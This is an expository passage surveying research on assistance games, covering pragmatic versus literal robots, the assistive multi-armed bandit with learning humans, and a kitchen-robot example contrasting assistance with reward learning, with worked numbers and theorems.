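The following year, Malik and colleagues used their faster planning method to solve larger cooking games, and waiting again served as a signal. In one game, the person wanted either tomato soup or a sandwich without tomato. In the best solution, she prepared tomatoes if she wanted soup and did nothing if she wanted a sandwich. Someone cooking alone would waste a turn by doing nothing, but here preparing bread might have confused the robot because bread fit both recipes.

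They also ran a pilot study in which 12 people worked with a pragmatic and a literal virtual robot on tasks with two to five recipes. The pragmatic robot did clearly better only with five recipes, and its advantage across all tasks was marginal (p = 0.08). Ten of the 12 participants preferred it. The researchers had told participants which robot expected to be taught, so the study provides little evidence about whether people teach without being told to. However, many said they had behaved much the same with both robots, and one described choosing ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as fast as possible.

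### People who are not teaching

A pragmatic robot can find a message in an action when the person intended none. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan give the example of a robot that watches someone walk along a pavement and has to infer whether the grass is off limits. Someone who was teaching the robot would walk on the grass to show that it's allowed, so the robot takes staying on the pavement as evidence that it isn't. But the person may just be going somewhere and have taken the pavement for no particular reason, in which case the robot becomes too sure that the grass is forbidden.

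Their proof that a mismatch is worse in this direction rests on a ranking of four pairs, from best to worst:

1. a teaching person with a pragmatic robot
2. a teaching person with a literal robot
3. a non-teaching person with a literal robot
4. a non-teaching person with a pragmatic robot

The ranking follows from how the players are defined. The pragmatic robot is the best response to a teaching person, so the first pair does at least as well as the second. With a literal robot, a teaching person does at least as well as a non-teaching one, so the second pair does at least as well as the third. The literal robot is the best response to a non-teaching person, so the third pair does at least as well as the fourth. The proof still holds for irrational people, provided that teaching doesn't make things worse with a literal robot.

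The block game fits this ranking. With b at 0.2 and no mistakes by either player, the four pairs earn 2, 1.6, 1.6 and 1.2 on average. The last figure is low because a non-teaching person who wants the L places her block at the side half the time, and the pragmatic robot then builds the wide shape. For a robot that meets both kinds of people, the payoffs imply that pragmatic reading earns more on average only if the share of people who teach is above

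(1 − 3b) / (1 − b)

At b = 0.2, half of the users have to be teaching, and at b = 0.1, 78% do. This share rises as the robot becomes more confident and as its confidence becomes better justified. But people can't correct a confident robot if it reads them literally.

Milli and Dragan tested the objection on data from 60 people who moved through grids with three colours of tile. Each colour was either safe or cost points, which gave eight possible reward functions. Half of the test used people who earned points only for their own path. The others knew that a learner would watch their path and that they would also receive the learner's points as a bonus. As the theory predicts, the pragmatic robot did worse with the people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with those who were. The literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic one with the people who were trying to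 teach, which the theory doesn't predict, but this difference was not statistically significant.

Part of the explanation is that not everyone asked to teach does so as the model assumes. The literal model fitted better than the teaching model for 89.7% of the non-teaching group, but the teaching model fitted better for only 70% of the group asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with that mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal robot's hardly changed. The literal robot still didn't do better than the pragmatic one, so the real people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

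Giving the pragmatic robot a model that predicted people's behaviour better didn't help either. Milli and Dragan prove that a model can be better at predicting actions from goals yet worse at inferring goals from actions. Their example has nine observations, three from people with one goal and six from people with another. One model matches the frequency of every action exactly. Given the one action that both groups take, the robot using this model infers that the two goals are equally likely, although two of the three people who took that action had the second goal. A less accurate model overestimates how often the second group takes this action, and so gives the right odds of two to one. Its error compensates for the robot's prior, which wrongly treats the two goals as equally common. With the right prior, the accurate model would have given the right odds too. The example therefore shows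 that improving one part of a robot's model can do harm if another part is wrong, but not that predictive accuracy is useless for inferring goals.

Other results favor pragmatic robots. In simulations by Malik and colleagues with four recipes, pragmatic robots made the right dish about 98% of the time with a person who taught, against 87% for literal robots. With a person who did not teach, both made the right dish about 55% of the time. These are averages over rational and noisy versions of both the simulated person and the robot's model of her. *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022) trained artificial learners on demonstrations from artificial teachers. With 100 demonstrations per goal, a pedagogical teacher and a pragmatic learner scored 0.62 on a combined measure of inferring goals and reaching them, while a pair that was neither pedagogical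 nor pragmatic scored 0.15. Both studies used programs that behaved as designed, so they show how much performance depends on the two players matching, but not how often real people match.

Lazarski and Fisac reply to the objection by shifting the question to how much control the person has over the outcome. They argue that a pragmatic robot gives her more control because it responds more to her actions, even when its model of her is wrong. They are right in the block game. Someone who isn't teaching may get the wrong shape the first time, but she can easily learn that the pragmatic robot always puts its block at the side, so her own block decides the shape. If a literal robot is more than two-thirds sure of the L, she can never get the wide shape, however long she studies its behaviour.

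This shows that a robot can do worse on average and still be easier to correct, though it does not overturn Milli and Dragan's ranking. The reply is not backed by data from people, and it depends on the person being able to discover the robot's rule. Milli and Dragan suggest building simpler robots that people can more easily learn to teach, and a robot that always puts its block at the side is about as simple as possible.

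### Learning a code from rewards

Only one code can work in the block game, because a block on top rules out the wide shape and so has to mean the L. In other games several codes would often work, as with the paperclips and staples, and the players have to choose the same one. Fisac and colleagues note that people tend to settle on whichever solution stands out, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. Lazarski and Fisac use H0, the picture of how the person would build alone, as the focal point. Both players can then work out the same meaning for her moves without discussion, but only if they share that picture and she knows what the robot believed at the start.

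The players in the repeated game of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues can find a code by trial and error, because the assistant sees the reward after every round. They measure the shortfall against the best fixed pair of policies as assistance regret:

α · max over pairs of Σ r(πᴴ, πᴬ; θₜ) − Σ r(πᴴₜ, πᴬₜ; θₜ)

Here πᴴ gives the human's action for each θ, πᴬ gives the assistant's response to each human action, and r is a reward between 0 and 1. The guaranteed fraction α is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

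In this method, the human runs a planning algorithm that chooses policies for both players, as the imaginary coordinator did, but she can only carry out her own half, and the assistant doesn't know the other half. For each action she might take, the assistant runs a separate learning process, trying out responses and keeping those that earn high reward. An assistant making office supplies would learn what two paperclips mean by trying different products and seeing how much reward they earn. The assistant has to relearn some of this whenever the human's plan changes, so the algorithm must change the plan rarely. It does so √T times, up to logarithmic factors, and the total reward lost to relearning grows roughly as T^(3/4).

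The pair achieves the faster rate, √T, by having the human announce each change. Before play begins, the two players agree on a random sequence of human actions to use as an alarm and on a code for assistant policies. When the plan changes, the human plays the alarm and then the code for the new policy, which the assistant adopts at once. With two human actions, four possible responses and 10,000 rounds, the alarm takes 27 rounds and the policy four more. The alarm's length keeps the chance of it appearing by accident in normal play to at most 1 in 10,000. During those 31 rounds, the human's actions serve only to communicate, and the pair may receive no reward. Even so, leaving out constants and logarithms, the average loss per round after 10,000 rounds is 0.01 at the faster rate, compared with 0.1 at the slower one.

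Neither rate closes the gap between 63% and the full reward of the best pair, which exists because choosing a good code is hard. Suppose the human's actions only send signals, and each response by the assistant satisfies some values of θ and not others. With k signals the assistant can use at most k different responses, so the players have to find the k responses that together satisfy as many values of θ as possible. This is the maximum coverage problem, and guaranteeing more than 63% of the best coverage is NP-hard. A single designer who programmed both players would face the same difficulty. This is a worst-case result, and a game with few signals and few responses may be easy to solve exactly.

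The guarantees also require that the sequence of θ values is fixed before play begins. If an adversary can choose each θ after watching the earlier rounds, the players' losses can grow in proportion to T. In a game with two signals and three values of θ, they lose at least T/6 compared with the best fixed pair. The players choose their policies separately, so they can't coordinate their random choices, and the adversary can always find a value of θ they will get wrong at least half the time.

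The human in these theorems follows an optimisation algorithm for thousands of rounds, which no real person would do. The rounds are also independent apart from what the players have learned, whereas in the block game the goal stays the same from one move to the next and a misplaced block stays where it is. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open both the problem of long interactions under a single fixed θ and whether players can reach the faster rate without agreeing on a code beforehand.

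## The assistive bandit: helping a person who is still finding out what they like

In all the games so far, the person knew what she wanted and only the robot had to find out. But people often don't know whether they like something until they try it. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a robot that helps someone who is still learning her own preferences. In *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later*, Chan (2026) recalls that the project began because it seemed strange for assistance games to assume that people know their own reward function. Chan gives durian and cilantro as examples of things that are hard to judge without tasting them.

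In the earlier games, a robot that acted in the person's place missed the chance to observe her choice. The same is true in the assistive bandit, but she also experiences the result of the robot's action and learns from it, which can make her later choices more informative.

### A bandit with an assistant

A multi-armed bandit is a standard model of learning by trial and error, named after slot machines. A player faces N arms and pulls one in each round. Arm k pays a random reward with mean μₖ, which the player doesn't know at the start. If μ* is the mean of the best arm and aₜ is the arm pulled in round t, the regret after T rounds is

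R(T) = Σ (μ* − μ of arm aₜ), summed over rounds 1 to T

The player has to divide the rounds between trying arms to learn about them and pulling the arm that looks best. A strategy is consistent if its average regret per round falls to zero in the long run. Its total regret still grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

Chan and colleagues put a robot between the player and the arms. Each round has three steps:

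1. The person suggests an arm, based on the pulls and rewards so far.
2. The robot sees her suggestion and pulls an arm, which may be a different one.
3. The person sees which arm the robot pulled and what it paid. The robot doesn't see the reward.

The robot therefore learns about the arms only through her suggestions, and the same suggestion is more informative from someone who has tried every arm than from someone who has tried one. In an ordinary assistance game, the robot needs only a belief about θ. In *Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, an undergraduate thesis that led to the 2019 paper, Chan (2017) points out that the robot now also needs a belief about the person's beliefs. If her memory has |Φ| possible states and the robot knows how she chooses, its planning problem has |S|·|Θ|·|Φ| hidden states instead of |S|·|Θ|. Even if she remembers only how often each of four arms has won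 and lost, her memory can be in nearly two billion different states over 50 rounds.

Chan and colleagues therefore looked for an approximate solution. They trained a recurrent neural network, which carries memory from one round to the next, to play the robot's part with simulated people. Training used the simulated rewards to improve the network, but the network never received them as input.

### How a pair gets locked in

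If the person already knows which arm is best and only slips now and then, helping her is easy. The robot counts her suggestions and pulls the arm she has suggested most often. Let f* be the probability that she suggests the best arm and fᵢ the probability that she suggests arm i. Chan and colleagues prove that the expected regret is then at most

Σ (μ* − μᵢ) / (√f* − √fᵢ)², summed over the other arms

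however long the game lasts. With four arms and a person who picks at random one time in ten, f* is 0.925 and each fᵢ is 0.025. If the other three arms are each worse by 0.5, the robot loses no more than about 2.3 in total, even over a million rounds.

The same rule can fail badly with a learner. Chan and colleagues show this with a greedy learner, who always suggests the arm with the best average so far, and two arms, one of which has a known value. Suppose the known arm always gives a reward of 0.6, and the other gives 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. The robot pulls the arm she has suggested most often and breaks ties in favour of her latest suggestion.

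1. She suggests the uncertain arm and the robot pulls it. One time in five it pays nothing.
2. Her average for that arm is now 0, so she suggests the known arm. She has suggested each arm once, and the robot goes with her latest suggestion.
3. The known arm pays 0.6, as she expected. She has learned nothing more about the other arm, so she suggests the known arm again, which is now her most frequent choice.
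4. Neither of them ever pulls the uncertain arm again, and they lose 0.2 on average in every remaining round.

The robot treats each new suggestion as further evidence that the known arm is better, but all the suggestions are based on one unlucky pull. More rounds make the robot more confident without adding evidence. The same problem arose with the person who kept misjudging options A and B.

Lock-in requires both players to choose the known arm in the same round. Suppose instead that the uncertain arm gives a reward on the first pull and none on the second. Her average for it falls to 0.5 and she suggests the known arm, but the robot pulls the uncertain one again because she has suggested it twice. That extra pull may be enough to correct her estimate.

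A greedy learner can get stuck like this without any robot, so the theorem shows only that the robot fails to get her unstuck. The same robot does harm when the learner experiments. An ε-greedy learner, for example, usually suggests the arm that looks best but picks at random with probability ε. If ε is 0.1, she suggests the uncertain arm about once in 20 rounds, and on her own she would soon discover that it is better. The robot overrules these suggestions because the known arm is still her most frequent choice. Starting from the tie in step 2, there is a 90% chance that the robot never pulls the uncertain arm again.

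A robot can avoid this trap by setting aside some rounds to pull each arm in turn, whatever the person suggests, and following her most frequent suggestion in the rest. Chan and colleagues prove that such a robot can make the pair consistent if she suggests the arm with the best average more often than any other. The exploring rounds must continue indefinitely but become rarer. For example, a robot that explored only in rounds whose number is a perfect square would explore in 100 of the first 10,000 rounds and 1,000 of the first million. Each arm's average would approach its true value, so her most frequent suggestion would eventually be the best arm.

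### How much her choices have to reveal

If a robot never sees a reward, its performance is limited by the evidence in the person's choices. Chan and colleagues use Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, to express this limit as a lower bound on the mutual information between those choices and the best arm.

Call the best arm j*, and suppose each of the N arms is equally likely to be the best at the start. By round t the robot has seen her choices h₁ to hₜ and picks an arm, which is wrong with probability f. Someone who has seen the same choices could learn j* by asking two questions. The first is whether the robot's pick is right, and the answer is worth at most 1 bit. If the pick is wrong, the second is which of the other N − 1 arms is best, and the answer is worth at most log₂(N − 1) bits. The remaining uncertainty about j* is therefore at most

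H(j* | h₁, …, hₜ) ≤ 1 + f·log₂(N − 1)

The uncertainty at the start was log₂N, and the mutual information is the difference:

I(j*; h₁, …, hₜ) ≥ log₂N − 1 − f·log₂(N − 1) ≥ (1 − f)·log₂N − 1

With four arms, a robot that is wrong at most 10% of the time needs at least 0.8 bits from her choices, out of a possible 2. This simplified bound counts learning whether the robot is right as 1 bit. At that error rate, the information carries at most 0.47 bits, and using this value raises the minimum to 1.37 bits. With only two arms, the simplified bound is never above zero, so it gives no useful minimum.

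Her choices also can't carry more information about the best arm than the rewards she has seen. The robot therefore needs her to have tried the arms enough to know which is good, and to show it in her choices. No learner can satisfy the bound for long if the robot never lets her sample some arms.

Win-stay-lose-shift does very badly on the first count and perfectly on the second. The person suggests the last arm again if it paid 1 and switches to another at random if it paid 0. Alone, she keeps leaving good arms after a single loss. With arms that pay 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of the time, she chooses the best one in only 48% of rounds and earns about 0.18 less per round than if she always chose it, however long she plays.

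But the robot can infer every reward from her suggestions. If she repeats the arm it just pulled, the reward was 1, and if she names a different one, the reward was 0. The robot can then run the best known bandit strategy and ignore her advice about which arm to pull. Chan and colleagues prove that this pair can match the lowest regret possible for a player who sees the rewards directly. A person who suggested arm 1 after every win and arm 0 after every loss, regardless of which arm was better, would be just as easy to help.

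They tested this with four arms, each of which paid 1 with its own fixed probability, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and otherwise paid 0. A game lasted 50 rounds. Besides the ε-greedy and win-stay-lose-shift learners, there were three others:

- Thompson sampling picks each arm with the probability that it is the best, given the rewards so far.
- The upper-credible-limit strategy favours arms that might still turn out to be good, with some noise added. Researchers have used it as a model of how people play bandits.
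- The Gittins index strategy is optimal for an endless game in which later rewards count for less.

Chan and colleagues averaged regret over 100,000 simulated games for each learner. With help, the win-stay-lose-shift learner's regret fell from a little over 7 to 3.5. The best learner without help, which used the Gittins index, had a regret of 3.2. The researchers attribute the gap between 3.5 and 3.2 to imperfect training of the network, and that explanation fits the theorem.

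"The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit" compared 12 learners by how many bits their first five choices carried about the best arm. Learners whose choices carried more information tended to have lower regret after assistance, with a correlation of −0.82. This is weak evidence about learners in general, because ten of the 12 were versions of just two strategies, ε-greedy and Thompson sampling, with different amounts of randomness. But within each of these families, the less random versions were easier to help.

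Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found something similar for people who know their preferences but plan badly. In one of their examples, a driver who plans well merges the same way whether or not she cares about speed, while a short-sighted driver starts to overtake only if she does. In simulations with small random environments, seven of the eight biases they tried could make behaviour more informative than perfect rationality, when each bias was set to its most informative strength and the robot knew exactly which bias it was dealing with. When the robot treated a biased person as merely noisy, its conclusions could be worse than if it had watched nothing.

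### Giving up a turn to see her choice

In the version described so far, the robot sees a suggestion in every round without giving anything up. Chan and colleagues also study a "preemptive" version, in which the robot goes first and either pulls an arm itself or lets the person pull one. The person sees the reward in both cases, but the robot sees her choice only if it gives up its turn.

Chan built the 2017 thesis around this version and illustrated it with tea and coffee. One of the two drinks is worth 1 to a person and the other is worth 0. Each is equally likely to be her favourite. Each morning, before she wakes, the robot can make tea, make coffee or leave her to make her own drink, in which case the effort reduces her payoff by 0.1.

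If she already knows her favourite, the robot should leave the first morning to her and copy her choice from then on. If she doesn't know, that plan is a disaster, because her first choice is a guess and the robot will repeat it forever. Adding up the rewards over 15 days gives these expected totals for a person who learns her favourite from a single drink:

| Robot's plan | Expected total |
|---|---|
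| Watch on day 1, then copy that choice | 7.4 |
| Always leave the choice to her | 13.0 |
| Watch on days 1 and 2, then copy the second choice | 14.3 |
| Make a drink on day 1, watch on day 2, then copy | 14.4 |

Her choice carries no information on day 1 and one bit on day 2. The last two plans differ only by the 0.1 she saves when the robot makes the first drink. It matters most here that the robot watches her after she has learned something, and it matters little who makes the drink she learns from.

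In another of Chan's examples, the person is more pessimistic. She expects both drinks to be worth −1, so even a drink that gives her nothing is better than she expected. She sticks with the first one she has and never tries the other. The robot could watch her for weeks without learning her favourite, because she doesn't know it either. If the robot makes both drinks first, watches one choice and then takes over, the expected total over 15 days is 13.9, compared with 6 if it does nothing.

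The networks Chan trained on these cases learned to do the same. With the ordinary learner, the network made one drink and watched once. With the pessimist, it made both drinks and then watched once. A third person learned her favourite after one drink but chose it only 80% of the time. With her, the network made one drink and watched for at least two rounds before taking over. As in the earlier example of looking ahead, watching a second time is worthwhile only because the network may then watch a third time.

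With noisier rewards, one sample of an arm isn't enough to judge it, and the robot has to decide how long to explore for her. In an illustrative example that isn't from Chan's work, one arm gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 40%, and neither player knows which is which. The robot pulls each arm the same number of times, lets a greedy learner choose once, and repeats her choice until round 20.

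| Robot's pulls of each arm | Chance that she picks the better arm | Information in her choice (bits) | Expected total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 12.0 |
| 1 | 70% | 0.12 | 13.4 |
| 2 | 79% | 0.25 | 13.8 |
| 3 | 84% | 0.37 | 13.9 |
| 4 | 88% | 0.47 | 13.8 |

Each extra pair of pulls makes her choice more informative, but from the fourth pair on, the rounds they use up cost more than the information adds. If she had known the better arm from the start, the robot could have skipped the exploring and earned 16. (A robot that kept checking could do better than the table suggests, because she goes on learning while it acts.)

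### Explore, observe, exploit

The networks that Chan and colleagues trained on the four-armed bandit behaved in much the same way over 50 rounds. At first they pulled the arms about equally often, which gave the person a good estimate of each. Then they let her choose and observed her choices. In the final rounds they took over and pulled the arm that her choices indicated she liked best.

A network trained to help someone who already knew the best arm watched her first, without an exploring phase, because her choices were informative from the first round. It then took over. A learner's early choices are mostly guesses, so giving up turns to watch them is a poor use of early rounds. Once she has seen enough for her choices to be informative, the robot should watch her as soon as possible, because each round of delay leaves fewer rounds to use what it learns.

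Chan and colleagues found this pattern by inspecting games played by the trained networks, and they don't prove that it is optimal. But Chan mentions in a post-mortem that hours of running a conventional planning program confirmed that the learned behaviour was optimal in some of the environments.

*Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021) also describes a method that lets the user learn before it infers much from her choices. The recommender system suggests items, and she accepts or rejects each one. She learns from the items she accepts but doesn't report how much she liked them. She rejects an item only when her experience makes her confident that another is better, so the system learns more from a rejection than from an acceptance.

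The method first builds up her experience by offering items she is likely to accept, and only afterwards starts eliminating the items she rejects. In the standard case with ten items, the system collects 200 acceptances before it starts eliminating if the permitted chance of error, δ, is 10%, and 2,000 if δ is 1%. Yao and colleagues prove that the number of recommendations must grow in proportion to 1/δ, whatever method is used. A system that saw her rewards would need a number proportional only to log(1/δ), which doubles when δ falls from 10% to 1%.

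In the preemptive game, how much the robot can add depends heavily on the learner. Chan's thesis reports average total rewards over 100,000 games with four arms and 15 rounds, where giving up a turn carried no extra penalty. The best possible average for a player who sees every reward is 10.25. The table also includes a learner called the "knowledge gradient", who counts what a pull would teach her as part of its value.

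| Person's strategy | Alone | With the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 8.48 | 9.94 |
| ε-greedy | 9.19 | 9.42 |
| Thompson sampling | 9.24 | 9.38 |
| Knowledge gradient | 10.17 | 10.25 |
| Gittins index | 10.25 | 10.25 |

Win-stay-lose-shift again gained the most, and the network learned to use the person's reactions as a substitute for the reward. But to find out whether its last pull had been rewarded, it had to let her take a turn, and if the pull hadn't been rewarded, she would use that turn to pull a random other arm. With the Gittins learner, the network learned almost never to intervene, because she was already playing as well as anyone could.

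In the 2019 experiments, help in the preemptive game lowered regret for the ε-greedy, win-stay-lose-shift and upper-credible-limit learners. Help also lowered regret for these three in a third version, in which the players alternate. Chan and colleagues expected alternation to be harder because the robot has to act early, when it knows little, and the person has to act late, when she may make a mistake even though both could have settled on the best arm. Alternation also removes the robot's main decision, which is when to watch.

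### If the robot assumes that she knows

Most of these gains depend on the robot recognising that the person is learning. Chan and colleagues first measured what a passive observer would conclude from a learner's first five choices. They scored the observer by the probability density its belief gave to the true payoffs, on a logarithmic scale where the prior scores 0. For the ε-greedy learner, an observer with the right model scored 0.49, while one that assumed the learner already knew the best arm scored −0.23. The mistaken observer also scored below zero with the Thompson-sampling and upper-credible-limit learners, so in three cases out of five it would have done better to ignore the choices.

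A robot that acts on such beliefs makes the outcome worse. The next table shows the change in total reward over 50 rounds, compared with leaving the learner alone, in the original version, where the robot sees every suggestion.

| Actual learner | Robot has the right model | Robot assumes she is ε-greedy | Robot assumes she already knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | +2.13 | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | +0.94 | −1.97 |
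| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | +0.33 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | +2.43 | +1.76 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.09 | −1.50 |

The ε-greedy learner loses the most, as the lock-in argument implies, because the robot overrules the occasional experiments through which she learns. The Gittins learner's losses in the first column come from imperfect training, since the robot could have avoided them by always following her suggestions.

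A robot that assumes the person is learning may still fail to help if it assumes the wrong learning strategy. A robot trained with a Thompson-sampling learner left the ε-greedy learner 2.18 worse off, and one trained with the Gittins learner made five of the six people it was paired with worse off, including the one who already knew the best arm. Assuming an ε-greedy learner was safest, since it helped all four learners who had room to improve. In the shorter preemptive games of the 2017 thesis, robots with the wrong model of how such people learned still did better than no help in 7 of 12 pairings.

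A noisily rational model with a fixed β can't correct for this by assuming a higher rate of mistakes, because it applies the same noise level to every choice. *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (2022) models a user whose estimate of an item becomes accurate only after she has experienced similar ones. Her choices may be reliable for kinds of film she has often seen and close to random for the rest, and how quickly they improve for each kind depends on what the system shows her.

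Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021), in *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, extend the model to people who avoid risk more than their interests justify. Their robot uses its knowledge of this bias to make better choices for the team, and a brief evaluation supports the method. However, the robot also sees the rewards, which removes the central difficulty of the original game, where the person's choices are the robot's only evidence.

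### Watching a learner without helping

All the learners in these experiments were programs, and the robot's designers knew exactly how each one worked. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, ask what an observer can infer with weaker assumptions. Their observer watches a learner act, without being able to intervene, and tries to work out her reward function.

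One version assumes only that the learner's average regret falls to zero. An observer that always names the learner's latest action as the best does nearly as well as she does, with total regret at most 1 higher when rewards lie between 0 and 1. But the observer may never learn anything about her other preferences. If she takes the same action every time, she may love it and dislike everything else, or she may be indifferent between all the actions. Her behaviour is optimal in both cases, so the observer can't tell which is true, however long it watches.

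The observer can learn more if her choices gradually approach those of a noisily rational person with a known β. The observer can then recover the whole reward function, up to an added constant, from the rates of her mistakes. If her own estimates improve quickly enough, the observer's average error shrinks roughly as 1/√T.

Both versions assume that the learner will find out what she likes on her own. This is a reasonable assumption for an observer, but it can fail when a robot takes some of her turns, as the locked-in pair shows. However, if she never tries the better option, an assistant can try it for her, which an observer cannot do.

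Looking back in 2026, Chan says that almost nobody in AI safety has built on the 2019 paper, mainly because assistance games are too hard to apply directly to large models and complicated settings. By 2022 the usual approach was to train a reward model on human preferences and then optimise a neural network against it. No person acted alongside the network, and the method did not account for people's uncertainty about what they want. Chan also doubts that the formal models of assistance were very fruitful as theory.

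In the post-mortem, Chan is also ambivalent about the paper's narrow scope. Reviewers had rejected an earlier, more general version, partly because most of its experiments were on bandits and its practical lessons were unclear. Restricting the paper to bandits made the theorems easier to prove and got the work published, but Chan thinks it removed most of what made the original model interesting. In a bandit, pulling an arm doesn't affect later rewards from any arm, so the robot can explore for the person without leaving her in a worse position. In other settings exploring can leave her worse off, such as when she moves to a city to find out whether she likes it.

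Abdel Sadek and colleagues are an exception to this neglect. They call the 2019 paper the closest work to their own, and they leave open how much more an observer could learn if it could also act through the learner.

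## The kitchen robot: doing what is certain while waiting for the person's choice

In the preemptive bandit, the robot did no work in any round it spent watching. In many tasks, though, part of the work is the same whatever the person wants, so the robot can do that part while it waits to learn more. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah, Freire et al., 2020) uses a kitchen example to show what a robot gains by doing that part first and leaving the rest until it knows more.

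Rohin Shah, the lead author, explained the example on the podcast TalkRL. Alice wants a pie, but the robot doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, and it can't reach her at the office. The crust is the same for all three, so the robot can make the crust, wait for her to come home, ask about the filling and then finish the pie.

### One policy or two modules

A common robot design prevents this plan. One module estimates what the person wants from questions, comparisons or demonstrations, and a second module uses that estimate to choose actions that maximise expected reward. Shah and colleagues call this reward learning, and standard IRL is an example. They call the alternative assistance, where a single policy does both jobs, as in an assistance game.

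The estimate in reward learning can be a full probability distribution, so a reward learner doesn't have to ignore its uncertainty. But it can't make a plan that depends on something it will learn later. The distinction concerns what the system does once it is running, not how developers train it. Shah points out that developers could use human feedback to train either kind of system.

To see what the pie plan is worth, suppose the crust takes three steps, asking and filling take one step each, and Alice comes home after the third step. The right pie is worth 10, a wrong one is worth nothing, and each step until the pie is ready subtracts 0.5.

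| Plan | Steps | Chance of the right pie | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the crust and guess the filling | 4 | 1/3 | 1.3 |
| Wait for Alice, ask, then make the whole pie | 8 | 1 | 6.0 |
| Make the crust, ask, then add the filling | 5 | 1 | 7.5 |

A reward learner can follow only the first two plans. The third plan gains 1.5 by using the three steps when the robot would otherwise be idle.

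When the robot makes the crust, it takes over a step Alice could have done herself. It loses no evidence about her goal, because the crust, like the first block in the building game, is the same for every goal. The robot therefore loses the least evidence by taking over the steps that every goal shares.

This holds only if the robot's list of goals is complete. Suppose Alice may not want a pie, and an unwanted crust wastes ingredients worth 3. Starting early is then worthwhile if the chance that she wants something else is below one third, but a robot whose list contains only pies never checks this because it assumes she wants one.

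### The formal relation

Shah and colleagues prove that reward learning in which the robot can ask questions is equivalent to a restricted form of assistance, which they call two-phase communicative assistance. Informally, "two-phase" means that the robot first forms a belief about θ by interacting with the person and then acts on that belief without being able to ask more questions, and "communicative" means that the person's role is to inform the robot.

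An optimal assistant therefore does at least as well as an optimal reward learner at the same task, because it can ask everything first. It does better when the best plan breaks one of the restrictions, as the pie plan does by having the robot start work before it asks the question.

Shah and colleagues also considered an often-suggested compromise in which the two modules alternate, perhaps with ten steps of learning and then ten of acting. Shah says this doesn't work because the modules still don't communicate. In the pie example, the acting module would get its turn while Alice was at the office, and it would guess a filling because it plans as if its current belief were final.

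These results concern agents that plan perfectly, and Shah acknowledges that the paper doesn't show how to build one. Exact planning is as intractable here as in other assistance games. *AssistanceZero* addresses approximate planning in larger environments.

### What to ask, and what to pick up by watching

The second benefit is a better choice of questions. Shah imagines a household robot that first asks what time Alice likes dinner, which is reasonable, then what colour she would paint her house, and then where she would want to hide if aliens came from Mars. All of these questions are about θ, so a module that only learns θ has no basis for skipping any of them. To determine that the last one can wait, the robot has to predict which situations it will face, and the other module makes those predictions.

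Suppose there are 100 such questions, each with two equally likely answers and a 5% chance of ever mattering. If one does matter, knowing the answer is worth 0.5 more than guessing. Answering a question takes Alice time and patience, a burden of 0.1. If the robot asks all the questions at the start, it gains 2.5 on average but burdens her by 10. If it asks each one only when the situation arises, it asks about five, for an average net gain of 2, even though each answer carries exactly one bit in both cases.

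The robot can wait to ask only if Alice will be reachable when it needs the answer. If she won't be, it should ask beforehand, but with these numbers it should ask only about things that have more than a 20% chance of mattering.

The third benefit is that the robot can learn from what Alice does for her own purposes. In Shah's example, the robot starts with an obvious task, putting the dirty dishes in the dishwasher, while Alice begins to collect the ingredients for a pie. The robot notices and fetches the mixing bowl and the egg beater. A reward learner could watch her make an entire pie and help with the next one, but not with the one she was making.

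The robot does the work that Alice's choice has already settled and leaves the choice to her. If it had also fetched the ingredients, it would have had to guess which ones, and it would not have seen her pick them.

### Two hands on one joystick

Alice and the kitchen robot can do different jobs at the same time, whereas in shared autonomy, also called shared control, a person and software operate the same machine. *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy* (2024) defines shared autonomy as a framework in which the robot's behaviour blends the person's input with the robot's own assistance. For example, a person might push a joystick to send a robot arm towards a cup while software adjusts the arm's path. The software detects every push, even when it moves the arm in a different direction. In this respect, shared autonomy resembles the first version of the assistive bandit,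 in which the robot saw a suggestion in every round.

Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, treat the person's goal as the hidden part of a POMDP. Because solving this exactly would take too long for a moving arm, they use an approximation called QMDP, or hindsight optimisation. It scores an action a in situation s, under belief b, as

Q(b, a) = Σ b(θ) · Q(s, a; θ), summed over every θ

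and the robot takes the action with the highest score. Each Q(s, a; θ) is the reward from taking action a now and acting perfectly for θ from the next step on. The robot could only do that if it knew θ by then. The formula therefore takes account of uncertainty for one step and assumes that it vanishes afterwards.

Hindsight optimisation lets the robot help before it is sure of the goal. If two cups stand close together, the robot moves its arm forward because that scores well for both. For the same reason, the kitchen robot would make the crust. An older approach, predict-then-blend, first predicts a single goal and gives little help until it is confident.

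Once the crust is ready, the formula goes wrong. Suppose Alice is now at home but silent, and that answering a question costs her 0.2. The robot's options score as follows:

- Guessing a filling scores 10/3 − 0.5, or about 2.8.
- Asking scores 10 − 1 − 0.2 = 8.8.
- Waiting for one step scores 10 − 1 = 9, because the formula assumes that the robot will know the filling by then.

So the robot waits. One step later it has learned nothing and the scores are the same, so it keeps waiting until she speaks. An exact planner would ask at once, because waiting reveals nothing. Under the formula, every action's score already includes the value of perfect information, so no action can score higher by revealing something. A robot that plans this way never acts in order to learn, though it may learn from what it happens to see.

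Javdani and colleagues argue that this matters little in shared control. A person with a hand on the joystick gives input all the time, so the robot gets evidence without seeking it, and frequent questions would be annoying. The argument depends on steady input, which Alice does not provide.

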